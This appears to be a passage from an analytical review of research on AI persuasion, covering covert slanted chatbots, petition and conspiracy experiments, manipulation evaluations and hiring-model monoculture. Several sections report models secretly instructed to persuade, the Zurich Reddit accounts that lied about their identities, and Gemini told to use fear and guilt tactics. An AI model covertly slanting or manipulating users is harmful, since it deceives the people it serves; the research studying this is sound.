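In the political experiments described so far, researchers chose what people talked about and mostly measured their opinions right after the conversation. In ordinary use, people mention politics now and then, between requests for recipes and help with emails, and weeks may pass before they vote or otherwise act on what they read. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slanted chatbot in conditions much closer to ordinary use.

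Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing this. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, or about 11 times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. (The ratio looks larger there, but the 1 is a rounded figure, so the true ratio could be as low as 14.)

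The study's abstract gives no confidence intervals, but the sample size allows a rough estimate. With about 1,050 people in each group, the margin of error on the covert effect would be about 0.085 standard deviations, so the true effect could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that range, and dropouts would widen it. Even 0.12 is only a third of the effect of the open conversation. The abstract also omits how often the topic came up, whether users noticed the slant, and which policy and model the researchers used.

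In the third group, a single conversation changed many participants' minds, so the covert chatbot's small effect is hard to explain by unusually stubborn participants or by a policy that nobody changes their mind about.

The chatbot leaned strongly because it had been instructed to. It would presumably have scored very badly on a bias metric that compared its answers on this policy with those of the unmodified version, yet its users ended up with almost the same opinions as everyone else.

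### What open persuasion achieves

Survey experiments on AI persuasion usually find much larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 people talked to one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions in conversations averaging nine minutes. On a scale from 0 to 100, talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than reading a single message from it, which implies shifts of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. According to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring the answers to each person had little effect.

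Views on presidential candidates are harder to shift. In a study that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, published by the American think tank AEI. That is roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. An article on the website Brewminate reports shifts of about 10 points in views of candidates in Canada and Poland, and of 10 to 14 points in views on legalising psychedelics.

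Newer models can be more persuasive than expert humans. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the topics and paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models by about 13. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

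The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 rated their opinions a second time. In this group, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of talking to a human from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but it covers a much longer period than earlier ones.

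These studies don't contradict the eight-week experiment, which also found a large effect when the chatbot argued openly. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) surveyed 19,145 people for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. We still need to explain why a covertly slanted chatbot persuaded people so little over two months of use.

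### Little exposure

The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, which may have been rare for many users. In the sample of American conversations with Claude that Anthropic analysed, 5.75% touched on politics or social issues. At that rate, someone who had five conversations a week would discuss such topics in two or three of their 40 conversations over eight weeks, and perhaps none would concern the policy.

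Lack of exposure could explain the whole gap, even if a covert conversation about the policy were exactly as persuasive as an open one and its effect never faded. The average effect would then be only 0.034 standard deviations if about 9% of participants had such a conversation (0.034/0.36) and the rest never raised the topic. The effect on those few participants would be large, even though the average is small.

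Political scientists often divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that an estimate of real influence has to include both. Survey experiments ensure that people receive the message by paying them to read it, but outside experiments, getting people to read it is a serious obstacle. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 midterms that sent voters text messages from a chatbot. Only 1.7% of the voters replied. If everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points, the average shift across all the voters contacted would be about 0.2 points.

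Velez and colleagues could check how much exposure matters by looking only at people who brought up the policy and comparing those who used the covert chatbot with those who used the unmodified one. A large difference between these two groups would mean that the slant works on people who encounter it. Comparing people only within the covert group would be misleading, because people who bring up economic policy probably differ from those who don't in how firmly they hold their views.

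### Weaker arguments when hidden

A chatbot that hides its purpose may also argue less well, though probably not because of the secrecy itself. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, but taking away its evidence and reasoned counterarguments did. Without these, 5.7% of the people who had leaned towards believing the conspiracy ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5% when the AI could argue normally.

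So if hiding an argument weakens it, the more likely reason is that there is less room for facts. A user who asks for help with a tax form will notice if the answer includes six paragraphs on trade policy. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with the debaters suggests how much this matters. When they made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect dropped by 4.2 points, or a little under a third.

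That is a modest loss given that the AI made two-thirds fewer claims. Across the conditions tested, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If the same relation held for very short arguments, the AI would have to drop to about one claim per conversation to lose nine-tenths of its effect. A remark slipped into an answer about something else could well contain only about one claim, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data.

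Other covert experiments suggest that hidden slant can still have a considerable effect when people are certain to encounter it. The writing assistant that Jakesch and colleagues tested moved people's reported opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations in one sitting, roughly six times the effect of eight weeks with the covert chatbot. Everyone in that experiment wrote about the topic on which the assistant was slanted and reported their opinions soon afterwards.

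*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives further reason to doubt that slants weaker than the one in the field experiment change opinions. It reports that models persuaded people when the models were instructed to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only gave information. The confidence interval ruled out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This conflicts with the shift of up to 5 points that Aldahoul and colleagues reported for informational conversations, and so weakens the evidence that default leans move opinions.

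### Decay

Opinions also drift back. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In Hackenburg and colleagues' later study, about 15% remained after a median of ten months. If opinions kept losing 60% of the shift every month, almost nothing would be left by then, so the fading apparently slows down. (The two studies used different models, so this is only a rough comparison.)

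Decay alone can't explain the eight-week result. If the covert arguments were spread evenly over the eight weeks, they would be four weeks old on average at the end. If 39% of their effect survived, the observed effect of 0.034 standard deviations would have been about 0.09 without fading, still only a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

The open conversation had an advantage in this comparison because it came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had presumably had little time to fade. Some of that effect would fade too, and at the same rate it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 after a month.

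The eight-week experiment may also have missed a loss of confidence, because someone can become less sure of an opinion and still give the same answer on a survey. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations about issues including economic policy made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days.

These explanations can all be true at once. Hiding the persuasion removed about 60% of a chatbot's effect in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, and a month of fading removes about 60% of what remains. Together they would shrink an effect of 0.36 standard deviations to less than 0.06, even if every participant had a full conversation about the policy. A moderate lack of exposure would then be enough to lower it to 0.034. But persuasion may work differently for books than for economic policies, so the true contributions could be very different.

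The experiment can't separate them, because the open conversation differed from the covert arguments in more than openness. Everyone had it, it was only about the policy, and it was more recent. Two more groups would help a lot. One could have a single covert conversation about the policy just before the final survey, which would remove the differences in exposure and timing. The other could have the open conversation in the first week, which would show how much of its effect lasts.

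### Whether laboratory results overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli reached a similar view nine days before they posted their results. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", since participants volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

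He also argues that AI persuasion should have had a detectable effect in the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated adverts, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an advert can't answer a voter's objections and a one-point effect would be impossible to distinguish from a four-point polling error. The low response to campaign chatbots is a much better argument, because it shows directly that most people won't start the conversation.

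AI persuasion can still be useful to a campaign despite low response rates, since other methods have the same problem. Simon, who also thinks attention is the main bottleneck, cites a 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, which estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

In at least one field experiment, covert AI seems to have been persuasive. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to arguments that changed or seriously challenged their view, or about one for every 13 comments. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch,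 2026) reports that this put the accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users.

Linch still thinks that AI has had little persuasive effect so far, but suggests that laboratory studies may understate how persuasive models can be, because ethical rules prevent researchers from letting the models lie. The Reddit accounts did lie, posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Their success also supports the idea that exposure is the main difference. Reddit users didn't know they were arguing with a machine, but they had come to the forum for an argument, whereas people using an ordinary chatbot mostly want something else.

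Velez and colleagues' conclusion is therefore reasonable for a chatbot that waits for politics to come up, but less secure for one that raises politics itself. A company that wanted to influence its users could have its chatbot mention a policy in answers about prices or jobs. This would increase users' exposure to the slant but also make it easier to notice.

The experiment also tested only one economic policy, on people who already had a view on it. Its chatbot argued against each user's view, while a model with a default lean pushes everyone in the same direction. A default lean's average effect could be even smaller, because some users will already agree with the model, and *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found no sign that conversations strengthened existing views.

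The experiment is a poor guide to choices on which people have no view. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare two hotels, or two candidates for a county court, has no earlier opinion to return to. They are certain to see the slanted answer because they asked for the comparison, and they may book a room or vote before the answer's effect fades.

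## Whether changed opinions predict changed actions

Political opinions matter mostly because people act on them, by voting, giving money or signing petitions. Most studies of AI persuasion, including the eight-week experiment, have measured only opinions. This is a reasonable shortcut if the chatbot that changes opinions most also changes behaviour most. A few recent experiments measured both, and their results give some reason to doubt that it does.

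### Petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a leading model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, about a cause such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or the welfare of pigs. The researchers told the model to persuade the person to sign a real petition and not to reveal that aim. A control group talked to a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

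People who said they were willing to sign could go on to a separate website, where they had to enter their first name, surname and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign, and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. Someone could still have typed a false name, but a completed signature is much better evidence of action than a ticked box in a survey.

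Compared with the control group, the persuasive conversations had these effects:

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Sent money raised in the study to the campaign group rather than elsewhere | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | – |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 | – |
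| Support for the petition | +0.07 to +0.20 SD, depending on the model's instructions | +0.15 SD |

Donations were about 8p higher per person. The effect on clicking was no longer significant without one petition, about child poverty.

The effect on signing was more than twice the effect on support when both are measured in standard deviations. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, which is at least 0.39 standard deviations because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 points. One likely reason for the larger effect is that the models' messages were aimed at getting signatures and included direct requests for them, whereas a chatbot's slanted description of an issue includes no such request.

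These were also small actions, and the researchers paid people to have the conversations. The effects may not last. In the project that compared AI with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised donations to Save the Children over three times as much as professional canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### The missing correlation

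The first petition experiment tested five models with three kinds of instructions each, for a total of 15 persuasive conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much each condition raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

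Opinions and actions may still be related. The conversations raised both on average, and a correlation between conditions can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. The result is evidence only about whether a chatbot that shifts opinions more than another also changes behaviour more.

Anyone who wants to use a bias metric to predict harm has to worry about that inference. Suppose a developer shows that models with higher bias scores shift users' opinions further. The developer has then validated the metric against opinions, and still doesn't know whether it predicts what users do. (Psychologists ran into a similar gap when they managed to lower people's IAT scores and found that behaviour hardly changed.)

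The experiments also suggest why changed opinions might not predict changed actions. In both, participants rated how much they had learned from the conversation. Conditions in which they reported learning more had larger effects on support for the petition (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but not on signing it (−0.15 and −0.16).

Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points over the control group. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A model that could mix all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

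### How much the null result can bear

The first experiment had only 15 conditions and the second had eight, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. For an 80% chance of detection, the true correlation would have to be about 0.67 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. The experiments are therefore decent evidence against a very close relation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but both results are easily consistent with a true correlation of 0.4.

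The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so there was little variation to predict. All eight effects on signing fell within 7.5 percentage points of one another, while the effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

Some of the variation in signing between the eight strategies was real, though. A test for differences gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected from chance alone, so roughly 69% of the variation (1 − 7/22.4) reflects true differences. By the attenuation formula, that much noise in the signing effects would lower a true correlation of 0.5 only to about 0.42 (0.5 × √0.69). The second experiment's main weakness is therefore that it tested only eight strategies. Noise may be a bigger problem in the first experiment, which had only about 430 people per condition. Sampling error alone would make each condition's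 signing rate vary by about 2 percentage points, and the true differences may have been no larger than that.

The results on learning are more convincing than the headline correlations. Across the same 15 conditions, learning correlated at 0.87 with the change in opinions, while the confidence interval for its correlation with signing reaches only about 0.39. That is a big difference even in a small sample, and it appeared again in the second experiment, where the researchers had preregistered the analysis. Part of the 0.87 may arise because people reported both their learning and their opinions in the same survey, so a group that happened to enjoy the conversation might rate both highly.

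Older research on persuasion suggests the opposite. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, reviewed 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, such as changing its wording or framing. The relative effectiveness of the messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. The review's main conclusion is that effects on attitudes and behaviour correspond well, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite it among works showing that they don't always correspond.

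O'Keefe's review draws on far more evidence than 23 conditions in two experiments, so changed opinions may still help predict changed actions. But a conversation in which a model answers objections and then asks for a signature differs from a fixed message, and the only direct evidence on such conversations so far shows no correlation between changes in opinion and action.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

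In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues split participants by whether they already supported the petition. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't support it, and signing rose mostly among people who did. Supporters have less room to move up a seven-point scale, but a further check suggested that this didn't explain the pattern.

If this is right, a survey of opinions could easily rank two chatbots in the wrong order. For example, among 100 opponents and 100 supporters of a petition, one chatbot might move every opponent one point towards it on the seven-point scale and get five more supporters to sign. Another might change nobody's opinion but get 30 more supporters to sign. The survey would show an average shift of half a point for the first chatbot and none for the second, although the second produced six times as many extra signatures.

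Users who already agree with a chatbot's default political leaning will hardly change their opinions, but they are the people most likely to act if the chatbot suggests signing a petition, donating or voting. A small average shift in opinion therefore doesn't rule out a change in behaviour.

We also can't tell from the small shift in attitudes after eight weeks of covert argument whether anyone voted or donated differently. An undetected effect on action seems less likely there than with a chatbot that agrees with its users, because the covert chatbot argued against each person's existing view and so had no existing supporters to spur into action.

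### Manipulative tactics, beliefs and money

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured beliefs and actions on a wider range of subjects. The 10,101 participants, from the UK, the US and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to favour one option. The rest read cards that were also slanted, so the experiment measured what the conversation added beyond reading one-sided arguments.

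Whether actions followed beliefs depended on the subject. On investments, the chatbot changed people's beliefs more than the cards did and made them more willing to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy. On policy, it made them more willing to sign a petition, but donations didn't differ significantly. On supplements, the groups differed in their beliefs but not significantly in how many people gave up part of a bonus for a trial or asked to consult an adviser.

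The supplement result is weak evidence of a gap between belief and action, because the chatbot wasn't consistently better than the cards at changing beliefs either. One version of the chatbot strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The petitions also came from invented organisations, so they measured only people's willingness to sign.

The experiment measured how often Gemini used manipulative tactics, which is close to a bias metric, and this measure predicted neither beliefs nor actions well. For some participants, the researchers told Gemini to use such tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. In the policy conversations, a grader model found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies with the instruction and 8.8% without it, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on what people believed or did.

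Some tactics may have backfired. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief and behaviour, while disparaging other people was associated with larger changes in belief. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number of tests. But if they reflect real effects, a metric that adds up all the tactics combines some that persuade people with others that make them harder to persuade.

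### Believing a conspiracy theory and posting about it

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, looked at a different action, telling other people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. With an ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.9 when it debunked it. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to 4.6 points, but the fall was still 11.0.

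In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five models scored whether each post supported the theory. Costello and colleagues counted someone as willing to spread the theory if the post supported it and the person put the chance of sharing above 50%.

| Model | Change in belief after promotion | Change in belief after debunking | Change in willingness to spread the theory after promotion |
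|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | +8.8 pp |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | +8.5 pp |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | +4.1 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | −20.8 pp |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it. The other three models raised belief in it a lot, but none of them significantly increased the share of people willing to spread it. Debunking cut that share by 23.9 percentage points across the four models and raised the share willing to post against the theory by 22.2 points.

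Judging by beliefs alone can be misleading. Claude changed beliefs more when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one, but debunking had the larger effect on posts.

The paper also reports that debunking affected posts 28 times as much as promotion did. That figure includes the conversations in which GPT-5.2 did the opposite of what it was told, so it exaggerates the difference. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, the ratio was about three.

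People whose beliefs changed more also tended to change what they would share, with a correlation of 0.41 after promotion and 0.34 after debunking. Belief change therefore explained less than 20% of the variation in posting. Debunking also kept its advantage among people whose beliefs hadn't moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone who has just read the objections to a theory may still half believe it but not want to defend it in front of friends.

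For ethical reasons, nobody posted anything, so the experiment measured intentions. O'Keefe's review gives some reason to trust intentions when comparing the effects of different messages. Intentions are less reliable for predicting how many people would post, because writing a post for a researcher has no consequences for the writer and no one replies to it.

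## Why effects differ, and what small ones add up to

Slanted models moved people's choices by up to 39 percentage points in a single visit to an online bookshop, but by only about 1 point over eight weeks of covert political argument. The table compares the main cases, and "planted" means that researchers created the bias.

| Study | Who or what was measured | Source of the bias | Link tested | Outcome | Effect |
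|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurdi and colleagues | People who took the IAT | Their own | Score to behaviour | Treatment of social groups | r about 0.10 |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-4 | Default | Model behaviour | Decisions that reused the test's words | r = 0.35 |
| Jung and colleagues | 16 models | Default | Model behaviour | Reference letters, neighbourhood advice | r below 0 |
| Lum and colleagues | 7 models | Default | Model behaviour | Stories, user profiles, lessons | Average rank correlation 0.12 |
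| Wilson and colleagues | 528 reviewers | Planted | User effect | Choice of interviewees | +26 pp (moderate bias) |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 writers | Planted | User effect | Reported opinion | About 0.2 SD |
| Salvi and colleagues | 2,012 readers | Planted | User effect | Choice of a sponsored book | +39 pp, or +18 pp if hidden |
| Alessa and colleagues | 70 shoppers | Default, extreme cases | User effect | Choice of a product | +32 pp |
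| Fisher and colleagues | 299 partisans | Planted | User effect | Division of a city budget | About 8 points of the budget |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Voters | Default | User effect | Stated political preference | Up to 5 pp |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 chatbot users | Planted | User effect | Policy opinion after eight weeks | 0.034 SD, or 1 pp |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 14,779 people | Planted | User effect | Signing a petition | +13 to +20 pp |

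The first four effects are correlations, and the other eight measure how far a slant moved people. Those eight use different units, but they can be roughly compared because one percentage point on a yes-or-no outcome is at least 0.02 standard deviations. The hiring reviewers' 26 points is at least 0.52 standard deviations, about 15 times the effect of the covert chatbot.

Six of the eight user studies introduced the bias deliberately. Alessa and colleagues used summaries that models had written by default, but picked extreme ones. Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment is the only one in the table that measured how ordinary output affects users.

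### What might explain the differences

Effects may differ because people resist a slant when they already have a view. Hardly any book shoppers have an opinion about a particular sponsored book beforehand, whereas everyone in the eight-week experiment had a view on the policy. But two results from Fisher and colleagues suggest that earlier views don't protect people much. If they did, a slanted chatbot should have had more effect on participants who knew nothing about the subject, yet the results on obscure political topics didn't change when the analysis included only those participants. This is a weak test, because most of the others probably knew little about the topics either. The budget task in the same study also produced large shifts, although Democrats and Republicans usually have firm ideas about spending on schools and police.

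Whether the model argues for or against the user's view seems to matter more. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, only attempts to weaken people's views worked. This makes the eight-week result more surprising, because that chatbot always argued against the user's view, which is the approach that usually works.

Another possible factor is whether the model selects the options or only comments on them. In the bookshop experiment, persuasion by the chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 points over simply showing those books first. Persuasion isn't always necessary, though, since the hiring reviewers saw only a tick or a cross beside each name. A system that removes an option has even more power, because users can't choose an option they don't see.

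How often the subject came up is a strong candidate explanation for the eight-week result, since everyone in the one-sitting experiments encountered the slant. Exposure alone may be enough to shift opinions. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that people in the later autocomplete experiments moved about half a point towards the assistant's view on a five-point scale, even when they didn't accept its text. But none of the studies in the table randomly varied how often people encountered a slant.

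A hidden slant is likely to be weaker than an open one but to meet less resistance, so its total effect could be larger or smaller. Telling the bookshop chatbot to hide its intent cut its influence by more than half, apparently because it promoted the books less strongly. But showing people a chatbot's secret instructions also cut its influence, by about half, in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. They estimate that this disclosure reduced persuasion on each of the 60 policies they tested by at least 2 points on a 100-point scale. Their method pulls the estimates for individual policies towards the average, which makes such a consistent result more likely.

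The last factor is timing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 15% of the AI's effect on opinions remained after ten months. This fading matters for votes, which people may cast long after a conversation, but not for purchases or shortlists, which they make immediately.

A study can measure the outcome immediately and still find no effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants found the chatbots more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, and the chatbots gave more facts, but donations did not differ between the groups. One possible reason is that some advisers encouraged people to give more and others encouraged them to give less. The average donations could then match even if everyone who got advice followed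 it.

Comparisons between studies can't show which of these factors matters most. The bookshop and the eight-week experiment differ in most of them, as well as in subject and in how much people cared about the outcome. Eight studies are too few to separate the effects of that many differences. The petition experiments are a little more informative because, like the eight-week experiment, they dealt with politics and included people with existing views, yet they found large effects. But their participants had a whole conversation about the petition and could sign it straight afterwards, so the two still differ in both exposure and timing.

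Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. They show that persuasion has more effect than placement, and that a chatbot has less effect when it is told to hide its intent or when its instructions are revealed. They also show that opinions drift back toward where they started.

### From percentage points to people

Even a tiny effect might matter if enough people use the same model. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* argues that a small but systematic bias can influence society when models spread it through "billions of daily interactions". Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* makes a similar point about a whole population using one biased writing assistant. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek defended the IAT's small correlations with a similar argument.

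A simple formula gives a rough estimate:

people changed = users × share exposed × shift among those exposed × share that lasts

If 50 million people use a chatbot, all of them are exposed, and it permanently shifts them by 1 percentage point, then it changes the minds of 50,000,000 × 1 × 0.01 × 1 = 500,000 people. This figure needs several corrections before it applies to an ordinary chatbot.

The first is to avoid counting exposure twice. Velez and colleagues' 1-point effect is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. It is also the total effect of eight weeks of use, so multiplying it by the number of conversations would overstate it. An estimate based on the effect of a full conversation does require multiplying by the share of users who have one. If 5% of users do and it shifts them by 21 points, the result is 50,000,000 ×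 0.05 × 0.21 = 525,000, close to the 500,000 implied by the 1-point average. If only 15% of the effect lasts, the result falls to about 79,000.

The estimate is also very uncertain. In an experiment of that size, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is roughly 4 points, so for 50 million users the true number could be anywhere from zero to more than 2 million.

Changes in opinion can also cancel out, because the covert chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. Suppose 60% of the 50 million support a policy, the rest oppose it, and the chatbot changes 1% of minds on each side. Then 300,000 supporters become opponents and 200,000 opponents become supporters. Half a million people have changed their minds, but support falls by only 100,000. If the population had been evenly split, support wouldn't have changed.

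A model's default lean pushes all its users in the same direction. If a model leaned against the policy just as strongly, it would convert the same 300,000 supporters and no opponents, so it would change fewer minds than the covert chatbot but reduce support three times as much.

But a default lean is probably much weaker than an instructed one. The most relevant figure is the shift of up to 5 points that Aldahoul and colleagues found when people asked a chatbot for information. With the same 5% exposure and 15% persistence, that gives 50,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.15, or about 19,000 people. If the conversations happened just before an election, little of the effect would have faded and the number would be closer to 125,000. The number could also be zero, since *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found no detectable effect from models that only gave information.

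These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured all four factors for the same model and issue. They also leave out cases where the model prompts people who already agree with it to act, as happened in the petition experiments.

Having more users increases the number of people affected but not the percentage, and elections depend on percentages. A widely used model is a particular concern because nothing offsets its lean. Suppose 1,000 advisers share the 50 million people equally, and each moves its clients by 1 point in a random direction. Most of these shifts cancel out, leaving a typical net shift of 1/√1,000 of a point, or about 16,000 people. A single adviser that moved all 50 million by 1 point would shift 500,000 people in one direction.

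### One screening system and many employers

In job screening, exposure and persistence are known, because the system assesses every applicant and a rejection doesn't fade. If a tool passes 50% of one group and 48% of another, it rejects an extra 2,000 of every 100,000 applications from the second group. A gap of that size is realistic, because GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white-sounding names by about 2 points in Gao and colleagues' audit, though most newer models did not.

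Applicants can usually try elsewhere, but that helps less if other employers use the same system. Researchers call this situation *algorithmic monoculture*. Suppose everyone applies to ten employers, and each employer passes 50% of group A and 48% of group B. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject someone is about 0.10% for group A and 0.14% for group B. If they all use one model that gives an applicant the same result every time, the chance rises to 50% for group A and 52% for group B.

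| Employers that share a model | Group A, rejected by all ten | Group B, rejected by all ten | Extra people shut out per 100,000 in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.14% | 47 |
| Five | 1.56% | 1.98% | 415 |
| All ten | 50% | 52% | 2,000 |

The same 2-point preference shuts out over 40 times as many extra people when all the employers share a model as when they use separate ones. People in group A still average 5 successful applications and people in group B 4.8, but sharing a model concentrates the successes among some people and leaves others with none. The two groups' shut-out rates also become closer in relative terms, because so many people in both are shut out.

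Real systems fall between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of current employees. The models were not language models, but the data show what happened to real people who applied for several jobs through one vendor.

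The vendor's models rejected about 42% of applications. If each decision had been independent, roughly 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four (0.418^4), but 10% were. Among people who applied to ten, 4% were rejected every time, also well above chance. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large American companies, where assuming independence accurately predicted the rate of total rejection. The comparison is imperfect because the jobs and the measure of success differed.

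To check whether the people every model rejected were just weak candidates, the researchers had the vendor score a random sample of applicants on 495 models. All 939 applicants with usable results passed at least 52 models. But applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

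The averages also hid racial gaps in individual positions. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which comfortably passes the four-fifths test. But about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. If the models had recommended those applications at the rate of the most successful group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of them.

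### Language models as screeners

Employers' decisions may not be independent even when they use different language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to make the same mistakes. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested this in hiring with ten open models from ten developers. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and the researchers varied the race, gender and age of one of them. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If the models chose independently and the applicants were evenly matched, about 1% of people (11 in 1,024) would be excluded.

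It happened to 5.6% with the base models, which had only learned to predict text, and to 17.3% after developers had trained the models to be useful assistants. The trained models were better at matching qualifications to jobs, so they agreed more about who was the stronger candidate. This, rather than prejudice, explains most of the increase.

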